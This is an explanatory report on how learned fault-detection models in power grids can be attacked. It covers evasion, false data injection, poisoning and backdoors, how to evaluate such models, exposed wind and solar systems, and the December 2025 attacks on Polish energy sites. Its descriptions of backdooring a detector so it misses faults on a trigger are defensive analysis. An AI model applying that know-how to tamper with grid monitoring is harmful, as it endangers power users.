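# Adversarial and cyber attacks on learned fault-detection models in power and energy systems

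## How do learned models find faults in power equipment, and how can they be attacked?

A fault is an abnormal condition in electrical equipment or on a power line, such as a branch lying across two conductors, a cracked insulator or a turbine bearing that has begun to fail. Utilities use protective relays to handle severe faults. A relay disconnects equipment within milliseconds of detecting a fault, usually because a current or voltage has crossed a limit set by an engineer. For a learned model, an algorithm derives the limits from examples, often thousands of recordings labelled, for example, "normal" or "short circuit to ground". The finished model then assigns labels to new recordings. Utilities and researchers use such models to detect faults, classify them by type and locate them. They also use them for predictive maintenance, which means forecasting a failure early enough to repair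 the equipment first.

A learned model depends on the readings it receives and the examples it was trained on, and an attacker may be able to alter either. How serious an attack is depends on where in the utility the model is used, how fast it has to respond, and whether a person checks its output before the utility acts on it.

### From the sensor to the repair crew

In a substation, a probe in a transformer's tank measures the temperature of the oil. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, places such probes in the lowest layer of its map of industrial networks. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. In the layer above the probe, a local controller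 gathers its signal and others from the same site. Some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models, for example to spot local anomalies.

The temperature reading then goes to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system operators use to monitor and control remote equipment. SCADA displays the reading on a screen, and a model may check the same stream for early signs of trouble. The reading then goes into a historian, a database that stores readings from across the site, and CISA places predictive maintenance at this layer. The business networks are above this layer and may hold data that the utility has exported from the plant side. Some utilities also send data to a cloud service.

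Measurements are usually processed before they reach the model. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory (INL) report by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), describes how software discards out-of-range values, fills gaps, rescales quantities with different units and lines up data that arrive at different rates. SCADA might deliver one sample every four seconds, a phasor measurement unit (a sensor that takes precisely timed readings of voltage and current) thirty samples a second, and a weather feed one value every five minutes. The model then computes its answer, which goes to an operator as an alarm or to a maintenance planner who sends a crew. Entergy Louisiana uses such a system with smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are close to failure, and Stewart and colleagues cite a company tally of 536 outages prevented.

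The model receives only measurements of the transformer. If a measurement is false but plausible, the model's other inputs are the main protection. Stewart and colleagues point out that a dip in voltage and frequency across the whole system is probably a real disturbance, while a dip at a single sensor may just be a bad measurement. A model that receives data from only one sensor cannot make this comparison.

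Some data are processed close to where they are measured. A relay reads currents and voltages inside the substation and acts there. The meter maker Itron is adding NVIDIA processors to a platform with more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, so that models can run on the meter itself. Processing data locally leaves fewer places where someone could change a reading, but it also puts a meter's model on the side of a building, where an attacker may be able to reach it.

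### Milliseconds, minutes, months

Protective relaying is the fastest use of learned models and leaves the least room for error. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual data window, the stretch of signal a model examines before deciding, at 1 to 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an operator to check the decision. Engineers want learned models for relaying because the old fixed limits rely on a fault producing a large current, and solar plants, batteries and other sources connected through power electronics often supply much less. A limit low enough to catch those faults may also trip on harmless events.

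Relays can also classify and locate faults, but much of the value of doing so comes in the minutes afterwards, when somebody has to decide which crew to send, with what equipment, to which stretch of line. Classification identifies the type of fault, such as one phase to ground or two phases together. Localisation usually estimates the fault's distance along the line. In one Vietnamese case from the scoping review, a researcher added a small neural network to conventional distance protection on a 118.5 km line and cut the average location error from 0.92% to 0.42%, which shortens a crew's search by roughly 600 metres. An error at this stage delays the crew, who will discover it when they arrive.

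Predictive maintenance runs over hours to months. Its inputs are slowly changing quantities such as temperature and oil level, or summaries of fast-changing ones such as vibration. A utility may run a long-term risk model only once a month. Duke Energy uses deep learning to monitor gas-turbine sensors and has cut downtime by over 30%, according to the trade magazine T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time*. People have plenty of time to question a forecast but little reason to do so when it indicates that a machine is healthy, so a missed fault (a real fault that the model classifies as normal) can stay hidden until the machine breaks.

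### How a model learns what a fault looks like

In a laboratory example of the procedure, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) uses a public set of vibration recordings from a two-horsepower motor. The makers of the recordings had deliberately damaged the rolling elements, inner ring or outer ring of some of its bearings. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi cut the recordings into slices of a tenth of a second and reduced each slice to twelve numbers, including the peak, the average and the strongest frequency. Each set of twelve numbers had one of four labels, either "normal" or one of the three kinds of damage.

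A decision tree learns cut-off values from such a table. The algorithm tries many questions, such as "is the peak above this value?", keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this within each branch until most examples in the branch share a label. A random forest combines many slightly different trees and outputs their most common prediction.

A neural network multiplies each of the same twelve numbers by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer gives a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. Training repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Larger networks can take the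 raw waveform instead of the twelve hand-picked summaries.

Both methods produce a boundary that divides the possible readings into normal ones and faults. On the bearing data, the tree, the forest and a small neural network all scored a perfect 1 on a measure that combines missed faults with false alarms (normal conditions reported as faults). But the boundary reflects only what separated the examples in the data, and doesn't represent a bearing or why a cracked one vibrates.

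Labelled data is often hard to get because faults are rare. A utility that has seen a dozen transformers fail has too few examples to train most models. Stewart and colleagues mention labelling data automatically from relay logs, which show whether a relay tripped at a given moment. Another option is to train on normal data alone and flag whatever departs from it. Most protection researchers simulate faults instead, which affects what anyone can conclude from their results.

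### What is in service and what is still research

Oelhaf and colleagues searched for work from 2020 to 2024 and kept 119 of 603 records. Only 16.0% of the 119 studies used any real-world data. Of 43 studies on fault localisation, 19 concerned transmission lines, and only one of those included a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which physical equipment responds to a simulated grid in real time. About 2% of studies released their code. Many studies reported near-perfect accuracy, mostly under noise-free conditions with every measurement available and no communication delay.

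In August 2026 the same group published *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on 9,022 simulated episodes from one 90 kV double line. A small neural network identified the type of fault with a score of 0.991 out of 1, but its location estimates were rather disappointing, with an average error of 10.2% of the line's length. A conventional locator with synchronised measurements from both ends of the line did better, though it had more information. The paper also identifies an obstacle that better accuracy won't remove. Utilities trust relays because manufacturers put them through standardised type tests and certification, and no widely adopted framework of that kind exists for learned protection.

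Outside relaying, by contrast, INL's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (2026), which calls AI "SI" (super intelligence), rates learned fault detection at 7 on a 9-point readiness scale. The technology has been demonstrated in laboratories and pilots and runs in systems that some utilities built in-house, but it is not yet widespread as a commercial product. INL expects it to serve as a passive aid for the first few years, while conventional protection continues to work independently for severe faults. Its case study is AWARE, a tool at Southern California Edison. According to *Computer Powered Resilience*, in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, AWARE combines waveform recordings with smart-meter information, grid models and SCADA data to distinguish between types of disturbance, such as an object hitting a wire.

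Executives reported faster adoption in an April 2026 survey of 60 investor-owned US utilities by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that deployments outnumbered pilots in 19 of 20 uses of AI. *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*, an article in the trade magazine T&D World, lists condition monitoring and early fault detection among the most mature applications. These results fit with INL's more cautious rating if many of the deployments are in-house tools or cover a small part of the network, because the survey counts utilities, not the equipment they monitor. Slow, advisory uses are in service, but learned relaying is still mostly limited to simulation.

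### The kinds of attack

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which sorts them by when they happen and what the attacker controls and knows.

An evasion attack makes a model already in use give a wrong answer by altering its inputs, without changing the model itself. For example, an attacker can slightly change the readings from a short-circuited line so that the classifier labels the line normal.

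False data injection is an older and broader idea from power engineering. It means replacing or altering sensor measurements before they reach the system that uses them. If an attacker replaces a transformer's true temperature with a forged one on its way to SCADA, an overheating transformer looks cool to the operator, whether or not a learned model is involved. Evasion of a fault model normally needs false data injection to deliver the altered readings, but much false data injection involves no model and no subtle changes.

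A poisoning attack tampers with training data to make the trained model faulty. For instance, corrupted maintenance records could lead a model that monitors transformers to treat a dangerous temperature as normal. INL notes that new generation on a feeder may change the system enough to require retraining, and each round uses new data that could also be poisoned.

A backdoor is a flaw, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. A fault detector with a backdoor could pass every acceptance test and then miss a fault when that pattern is present in the signal. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, which makes them harder to carry out than attacks that need control of only one.

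Experts disagree about how much poisoning matters on the grid. Oelhaf and colleagues think that poisoning and model tampering are less relevant in secured environments, where an intruder would often get further by manipulating the sensor data directly. INL is more concerned about training, because these systems collect large volumes of event data in one place, and argues that the training pipeline needs protection even where the running model poses a lower risk. Oelhaf and colleagues' scoping review excluded cybersecurity studies by design, so their view is a judgement by protection engineers rather than a finding from the 119 papers. It is sensible for a relay in a locked substation, but much less obviously right for a maintenance model that a vendor retrains on pooled data from several utilities.

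Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, as might a dishonest contractor who built a utility's fault classifier and kept a copy. A grey-box attacker knows only part, like an intruder who has collected a substation's sensor data but has never seen the model. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most submit readings and see the results, as a customer of a cloud-based fault-diagnosis service could. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, but researchers use it to study the worst case and to test defences against an attacker who knows about them.

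### Why small deliberate changes succeed where noise fails

A competent fault-detection model works despite the usual noise in its sensor readings. It seems odd that an alteration smaller than that noise can make it fail.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and reports a fault if the total is above zero. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of it cancels, but an attacker can choose small changes that all move the total in the same direction. With *d* inputs, a deliberate change moves the total about √*d* times as far as typical random noise of the same overall size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established this scaling for linear classifiers. A 20-millisecond window of three voltages and three currents, sampled 6,400 times a second, contains 768 numbers,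 and the square root of 768 is about 28. By this estimate, the model could withstand random noise about 28 times as large as the deliberate change that defeats it.

Many neural networks behave almost linearly when their inputs change only slightly, which is one of the older explanations for their vulnerability to attack. Decision trees have a related weakness, since a small change to a reading just below a cut-off can send it down the other branch.

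A model can pass tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) shows how a classifier can be accurate and withstand large random disturbances even though a very small, well-chosen change to almost any data point would make it give the wrong answer. Random sampling rarely finds such a change. Oelhaf and colleagues found that few fault-model studies test robustness, and the tests they list mostly add noise or vary the fault conditions. Good results on these tests are useful for everyday operation but provide very little evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

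The number of inputs can't fully explain the vulnerability, though. The bearing models had only twelve inputs, for which √*d* is about 3.5, yet six of the seven that Habibollahi Najaf Abadi tested against a grey-box attacker lost accuracy. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also found that real classifiers violate key assumptions behind the purely geometric account, and left open how geometry, the data and the model's design combine.

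*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a different geometric reason. The study measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For small images with 3,072 inputs, that set extended in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of any one class varied in only 10 or 20. A region that large passes close to almost every image, so a picture of a dog is never far from something the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attack better, but even the most robust had regions that extended in far more directions than real photographs do, and a decade of work has not closed the gap. The study did not test fault models, but the argument should roughly carry over, because training on a few thousand waveforms also leaves a model's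 output unconstrained on most possible waveforms.

Voltages and currents on a network have to obey the laws of circuits, while a photograph can have any pixel values. This helps the defender, because a careless alteration to power data produces readings that no real grid could generate. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that attack techniques carried over directly from image recognition are therefore not effective against machine learning in power systems, though researchers have since adapted them to get past the standard consistency checks. Those checks are part of control-room software that receives many measurements at once, whereas a model that works from a single vibration sensor has no circuit law to check its input against.

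## What do missed faults and false alarms cost, and how are they measured?

A missed fault leaves failing equipment connected to the grid, while a false alarm takes healthy equipment out of service or sends a crew to inspect it. An attacker can try to make a fault-detection model commit either error.

### What a missed fault costs

If a protective relay misses a short circuit, current keeps feeding the fault until a relay further away opens its own breaker. That takes longer and usually cuts off more customers, because the distant breaker also feeds healthy lines. For this reason WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, rates failed and slow trips as more severe than unnecessary ones in its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, WECC's counterpart for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states,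 describes a 2024 case in which protection failed to disconnect a generator from the 345 kV system during a fault. The failure could have damaged the generator, and was caused by an error that staff had left behind after working on the equipment.

Faults that develop slowly give operators more time to act, but they don't always use it. In July 2018, oil samples from a transformer at North Hyde substation in west London showed elevated moisture in a bushing, the insulated sleeve that carries a high-voltage conductor through the transformer's casing. The owner's response did not match the severity of the reading. In March 2025 the bushing failed and the transformer caught fire, most likely because of that moisture, according to NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system. The substation lost all supply, 66,919 customers lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of the following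 day. A predictive-maintenance model that wrongly reported the bushing as healthy could have led to the same fire, although no model made an error in this case.

### What a false alarm costs

On 25 February 2025, staff in Chile were resynchronising a communications module in the protection of a 500 kV double line when the protection wrongly tripped both circuits. This type of protection compares the currents at the two ends of a line, so it relies on data from the far end. The line had been carrying 1,800 MW, about 90% of its capacity. The grid split into two islands 1.6 seconds after the trip (Velar, 2025, *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*). The larger island collapsed in about four seconds and the smaller one after about four minutes. The blackout left 98% of the population without electricity (Batschke and Basualdo, 2025, *Electricity returns to most of Chile after a sweeping blackout*),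 and full restoration took up to 24 hours.

An unnecessary trip seldom does this much damage by itself. Velar, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout*, simulated the same event with all generators and emergency schemes working as the rules required, and concluded that the grid would probably have survived. The blackout involved no attacker or learned model, but the trip started in the protection's data link, where false data injection could also act.

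In maintenance, false alarms mostly waste time. A crew drives out to a healthy turbine, finds nothing, and takes the next alarm a little less seriously. *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), by WECC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes lost trust in a conventional tool that continuously simulates what would happen if a line or generator failed. Persistent problems with the tool had gone unresolved, and operators had lost confidence in its results for the region. At one utility, the alarms were switched off and wrong parameters hid the danger, so the utility went ahead with a planned line outage. The resulting cascade cut off about 250,000 customers, some for up to 9.5 hours. The parallel is only partial, because the operators lost confidence over generally unreliable results and the report doesn't mention a flood of false alarms.

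Conventional protection makes both kinds of error too. NERC calls these errors "misoperations", a term that covers failing to operate, operating late and operating when not required. WECC counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Six of them were failed or slow trips during a fault, which WECC considers a high number for one quarter. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). ReliabilityFirst attributes 39% of the misoperations in its region to human errors such as wrong settings. Conventional protection is therefore an imperfect baseline for learned models, but these rates are hard to compare with a model's test scores because utilities count errors per operation of the protection and researchers usually count them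 per slice of signal.

### Security and dependability

Relay engineers call the absence of unnecessary trips *security* and the absence of missed faults *dependability*. This meaning of security is unrelated to computer security. An attack that hides faults lowers dependability, and one that causes unnecessary trips lowers security.

Lowering a learned detector's threshold, the score at which it signals a trip, catches more faults but also causes more trips on healthy lines, as with a conventional relay's limit. A missed-fault rate therefore means little without the false-trip rate at the same threshold.

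*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compared the dependability of models at a fixed level of security. It used 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV double line, taken from the group's earlier work on fault type and location. Each simulation lasts one second and contains 48 voltage and current signals from eight relay locations. Every 2.5 milliseconds, a model examined the latest 20 milliseconds of signals and decided whether there was a fault.

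They compared three learned models:

- boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones;
- a compact neural network that takes the raw waveforms;
- logistic regression, a linear classifier.

For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that missed the fewest faults while signalling a trip in at most 0.1% of the fault-free windows they had set aside for tuning. They then tested the models on episodes they had not used for training or tuning.

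All three models scored above 0.999 on AUC-ROC, a standard measure in this field. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of faults caught against the share of false trips as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the chosen thresholds, leaving aside the first window after a fault begins, the boosted trees missed 0.007% of windows during a fault, the neural network 0.008% and logistic regression 1.99%. Logistic regression therefore missed about 280 times as many of these windows as the boosted trees, although their AUC-ROC scores differ by only 0.0007.

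A model can have a high area under the ROC curve and still be unsuitable for a relay, which has to work at a false-trip rate below 0.1%. That part of the curve is only 0.001 wide, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A model could detect no faults in that range and still score as high as 0.999.

The AUC-ROC also does not reflect other differences between the models. In the first window after a fault begins, which contains only a fragment of the disturbance, the boosted trees missed 2.1% of faults, the neural network 10.8% and logistic regression 29.3%. Missing one window matters little if the model catches the fault 2.5 milliseconds later. A more worrying failure is detecting a fault and then dropping the trip signal while the fault is still active, which logistic regression did in 11.1% of episodes, the trees in 0.31% and the network in 0.17%. Logistic regression also missed 4.8%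 of windows for single-phase-to-ground faults but only 0.2% for two-phase-to-ground faults.

### Small rates, many decisions

Most of the false trips came after the simulated breakers had cleared the fault, probably because the signals were still settling. The false-trip rate in these windows was only 0.12% to 0.16%, but the boosted trees gave at least one false trip signal after clearing in 11.3% of episodes, the network in 12.7% and logistic regression in 16.8%. A simple non-learned detector that responds to unbalanced currents, included as a reference, did so in 19.1%.

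A low error rate per decision can still produce frequent errors when a model makes many decisions. A hundred independent decisions with a 0.14% chance of error each would produce at least one error about 13% of the time. Real windows overlap, so their errors cluster, but each episode has several hundred windows.

Oelhaf and colleagues also tried tighter limits on false trips:

| Permitted false-trip rate | Missed windows: boosted trees | Missed windows: neural network | Missed windows: logistic regression | Episodes with a spurious trip signal after clearing |
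|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% | 11.3–16.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.195% | 0.039% | 16.13% | 1.6–2.2% |
| 0.001% | 1.575% | 3.128% | 45.87% | 0.2–0.3% |

The tightest limit almost eliminates false trips, but every model then misses many more faults. The network misses the fewest faults at the 0.01% limit, while the trees miss the fewest at 0.001%. The bottom row is the least certain because its thresholds depended on between zero and three false trips in the tuning data.

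In this study, a trip means a positive output from the model, which may not open a breaker. The researchers did not test relay logic that waits for several detections in a row, which would filter out some spurious signals. The simulated measurements were ideal and perfectly synchronised, and every episode contained a fault, so the data included none of the switching operations and transformer start-ups that can look like faults on a real grid.

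Real recordings suggest that this omission matters. In *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based, non-learned detector on 12,053 recordings from the French 90 kV network and checked 300 by hand. On those 300, the detector had a recall of 96.6%, but only 79.2% of its detections were correct. Most of the false detections were switching events and other brief disturbances that resemble faults. The researchers picked the 300 partly by how the detector had responded, so these percentages aren't estimates for the whole network.

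Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Oelhaf and colleagues point out in their evaluation framework that a study reporting 99% accuracy may have tested an easy task on a simple feeder, while one reporting 90% may have tested a much harder task. Of the 119 studies in their earlier review, 52.1% did not report the sampling frequency.

### A year of turbine alarms

Faults are rare in service, which affects how far an alarm can be trusted. Suppose a model checks a wind turbine every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, and 1.1% of those intervals are faulty, as in the turbine records used in *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). That gives 578 faulty intervals and 51,982 normal ones.

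Assume the model has a recall of 94% and reports 5% of normal intervals as faults. It catches about 543 faulty intervals, misses 35 and raises about 2,600 false alarms, or seven a day. The share of alarms that are real is called precision:

precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of intervals that are faulty, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For this turbine, precision is 543 ÷ 3,142, or about 17%, so roughly five alarms in six are false. Precision is this low even though the model isn't especially bad, because normal intervals outnumber faulty ones by 90 to 1, and false alarms on even a small percentage of them far outnumber the real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

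Now suppose an attacker falsifies some readings and recall drops to 80%, with the false-alarm rate unchanged. The table compares the attacked model with a useless one that always outputs "normal".

| | Before the attack | During the attack | Always "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty intervals caught | 543 | 462 | 0 |
| Faulty intervals missed | 35 | 116 | 578 |
| False alarms | 2,599 | 2,599 | 0 |
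| Precision | 17.3% | 15.1% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.8% | 98.9% |

Accuracy is the share of all intervals that the model labels correctly. The attack more than triples the missed intervals but lowers accuracy by only about 0.15 percentage points, because faulty intervals are just 1.1% of the total. Each point of recall lost therefore lowers accuracy by 0.011 points. An attack that hid every fault would still leave accuracy at 94.0%. A model that never reports a fault would have an accuracy of about 98.9%, higher than this model's accuracy with or without the attack.

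Researchers often balance their data before modelling, as Tusher and colleagues did, so that fault and normal records are equally common. If the test data are balanced too, accuracy better reflects the effect of an attack. In the example, it would fall from 94.5% to 87.5%. But precision before the attack would then appear to be 95%, even though most of the alarms a utility received in use would be false.

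Some studies report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score ignores correct "normal" labels, so a large number of them can't mask poor detection of rare faults. But it weights precision and recall equally, and a utility may care much more about one. Studies would be more informative if they reported recall and the false-alarm rate separately, before and during an attack at the same threshold, along with the share of faults in the data.

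Recall still has a weakness, because it counts faulty intervals and a utility needs to know about faults. The 578 faulty intervals add up to about four days, and they might belong to a handful of faults that each lasted for hours. Recall is 80% however the 81 extra misses are distributed among them. If the misses were scattered at random, the model would still raise an alarm for nearly every fault, perhaps a little later. But an attacker can choose when to falsify the readings, and 81 consecutive misses are enough to hide one fault completely for 13 and a half hours.

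## How exposed are the sensors, remote links and cloud services that feed the models?

An attacker who wants a model to miss a fault must first reach a sensor, a device that relays its readings, the database that collects them, or the computer that runs the model. At a wind farm or solar park, this equipment is spread over a wide area, usually with nobody on site, so the owner, the manufacturer and the grid operator all work through remote links. Much of the recent public evidence on exposure comes from these sites.

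### Where outsiders can reach the data

A sensor that only drives a dial in a substation is hard to falsify remotely, but once it sends its readings over a network, anyone who gets onto that network may be able to read or change them. A modern solar or wind farm has many networked devices. *Remote control and cybersecurity* (2026), an industry article, lists SCADA, plant controllers, weather stations, grid protection equipment and communication gateways among the things a farm needs to operate. The US Department of Energy points out that a central control room may run turbines spread across miles of countryside or out at sea.

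Foreign intelligence services already use connected sensors. Russian state hackers targeted internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands to follow military transports, including equipment bound for Ukraine, according to NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), the Dutch government's yearly assessment of cyber threats. The hackers wanted to watch through the cameras, which is much easier than changing a sensor's readings without being noticed.

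Attackers can also get in through remote maintenance. Technicians often maintain unstaffed sites by logging in from elsewhere, and the owner, the manufacturer and several contractors may each have an account. Lithuania bars companies from countries it regards as security threats, including China, from remotely controlling solar and wind sites above 100 kW. In *Thousands of wind and solar park systems sit exposed on the internet across Europe* (Mirko Zorz, 2026), Thomas Plank, chief executive of Tributech, says such a rule is reasonable but covers only who connects. An attacker who steals a maintenance account from a European supplier gets that supplier's access. These accounts matter for fault models because maintainers update software, and some controllers now run small models themselves.

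Manufacturers' cloud platforms can give attackers a single point of access to many sites. pv Europe, a trade magazine for the solar industry, lists remote control through cloud servers, often outside the EU, among the sector's main security gaps. It also reports that nearly 70% of small residential and commercial systems are connected to the internet and that their security is particularly poor. Euronews (2024) reported that, in the Netherlands, access to a single online platform could have given an attacker control of millions of solar systems. A large manufacturer probably employs better security staff than the owner of one solar park, so moving data to its cloud may well make a break-in less likely. But a break-in there could reach every customer at once, as well as the pooled data on which the manufacturer trains its models.

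Some inputs come from companies unconnected to the plant. A model that assesses a turbine's health by comparing its output with the wind speed needs accurate wind speeds. *Research recommendations Cyber Security for Offshore Wind Energy* (TKI Wind op Zee, 2019) called for research on how well wind farms would cope with corrupted weather data. Grid measurements pose the same problem. An article by Topsector Energie, a Dutch energy-innovation programme, explains that wind farms often adjust automatically to what they measure on the grid, so an operator with excellent security is still vulnerable to trouble elsewhere.

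These routes do not all lead to the same part of a model:

| Route | Inputs of a running model | Training data | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected sensors and gateways | Yes, usually at one site | Yes, if false readings stay in the historian until the next retraining | No |
| Remote maintenance access | Yes | Yes, if the account also opens the historian or the maintenance records | Yes, if the model runs on site equipment |
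| Manufacturer's cloud platform | Yes, possibly at many sites | Yes, if the manufacturer trains on the data there | Yes, if the manufacturer hosts the model there |
| Outside data suppliers | Yes, but only the quantity they supply | Yes, for the same quantity | No, unless they also supply the model |

The table is inferred from where the data travel, and nobody has confirmed it by tracing real attacks. Accounts of exposure at wind and solar sites mostly cover control equipment, with very little on training data or stored models. This may be because the routes on the right of the table are harder to use, or because researchers who scan the internet for control panels don't look for them.

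### 8,547 systems on the open internet

The best recent measurement came out on 6 October 2026. Modat, a company in The Hague that maps devices on the internet, and the Dutch government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found 8,547 systems at European wind farms and solar parks that are exposed to the public internet and should not be.

For Modat's *To See the Wind and the Sun*, researchers first mapped every operating wind farm and solar park in forty countries, covering the EU, the European Free Trade Association and the EU candidate countries. They then used machine learning to group similar systems found in internet-wide scans. This method reveals types of device that no detection rule yet covers, and the team found some it had not known to look for. Finally, they tried to match each system to a particular park and counted only those they could match reliably.

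| | Systems | Countries | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar parks | 7,942 | 34 | Spain 2,766; Greece 1,860; Italy 753; Germany 672 |
| Wind farms | 605 | 23 | Germany 212; Italy 192 |
| Total | 8,547 | 35 | |

The matching rule is the main reason the total is too low. *Duizenden systemen in wind- en zonneparken zeer slecht beveiligd* (van der Beek, 2026) reports that the researchers called it a lower bound because many more systems had the same characteristics but could not yet be tied to a park. The total also counts systems, some of which control several turbines or a whole wind farm. The 605 wind systems could therefore represent far more generating capacity than one would expect from the count, since the farms in the survey range from 10 megawatts to more than 4,500. A scan of the public internet also can't find systems on a private network, where an intruder may already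 be.

In other respects the figure can sound worse than it is. Soufian El Yadmani, Modat's founder, said that some of the systems had protection and others had none. The finds ranged from login pages, which can be attacked but don't in themselves give control, to a control page for one turbine that offered a stop button to anybody with a browser. The published totals don't separate the two kinds. There is also no count of all the systems these parks operate, so 8,547 can't be turned into a percentage, and Spain's lead may partly reflect how many solar parks it has or how easily the team could identify them. Modat sells the scanning product it used, but the NCSC's part in the work makes marketing an unlikely explanation for the result.

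The survey is indirect evidence about fault detection. It shows that outsiders can reach equipment at the sites where much of the data originates, and El Yadmani's point that an attacker could draw the same map within hours seems fair. It doesn't measure how many of the systems feed a learned model, or how many would let an outsider alter a reading.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

Just over nine months before Modat published its count, attackers had already shown what reaching many small sites at once looks like.

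On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell with snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant in Poland. The plant heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

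At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each farm to the distribution grid. These substations are unstaffed, and the grid operator monitors and controls them remotely. The attackers wrecked the equipment that handles this communication, so the operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them, though the farms kept generating. CERT Polska found no effect on the stability of the Polish grid, and its analyses indicate that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised it at the time. It adds that the attackers' access may have been enough to interrupt generation.

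In two cases the attackers also broke protective relays. An owner can notice a broken relay and replace it, but a relay or model that works normally on false readings shows no sign of a problem. It is unknown whether these attackers could have falsified readings, but they controlled equipment that carries a site's measurements to the grid operator, which is where an attacker would inject false data.

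Intruders had been active in the large heat and power plant's network since at least March 2025 and had stolen sensitive information about its operations. Security software blocked their data-destroying program when they launched it, and customers kept their heat. The owners of the wind and solar farms paid tens of thousands of euros per plant for destroyed equipment and weeks of running the sites by hand, according to PV Tech's *What solar asset owners need to know about cybersecurity and NIS2 compliance*.

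Officials disagreed about how serious the danger was. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system had never been at risk, while a senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* later said 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heat customers, and its finding about the 30 farms doesn't fit well with a large blackout. The more alarming claims may rest on unpublished intelligence, but the technical report does not support them.

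### The plant that blamed its contractor

In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed that a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, was also attacked the same morning. According to its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at about seven o'clock. Operators restored them quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

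Maintenance was under way at the time, and the plant's staff assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and took more than three months to establish what had happened. The intruders had explored the plant's network for 11 days, and afterwards they destroyed much of the evidence. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one device had kept its logs. CERT Polska recommends that operators trust the private mobile-data networks linking sites to grid operators no more than they trust the internet.

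The episode matters for fault detection because the staff mistook an attack for an ordinary failure, even with a turbine stopped in front of them. They would have far less reason to suspect anything if a model missed a developing fault.

### Who was behind it

Investigators agree that the attackers were linked to Russia but disagree on which group they belonged to. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used largely matched those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra, Berserk Bear, Ghost Blizzard or Dragonfly. The group had long been interested in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

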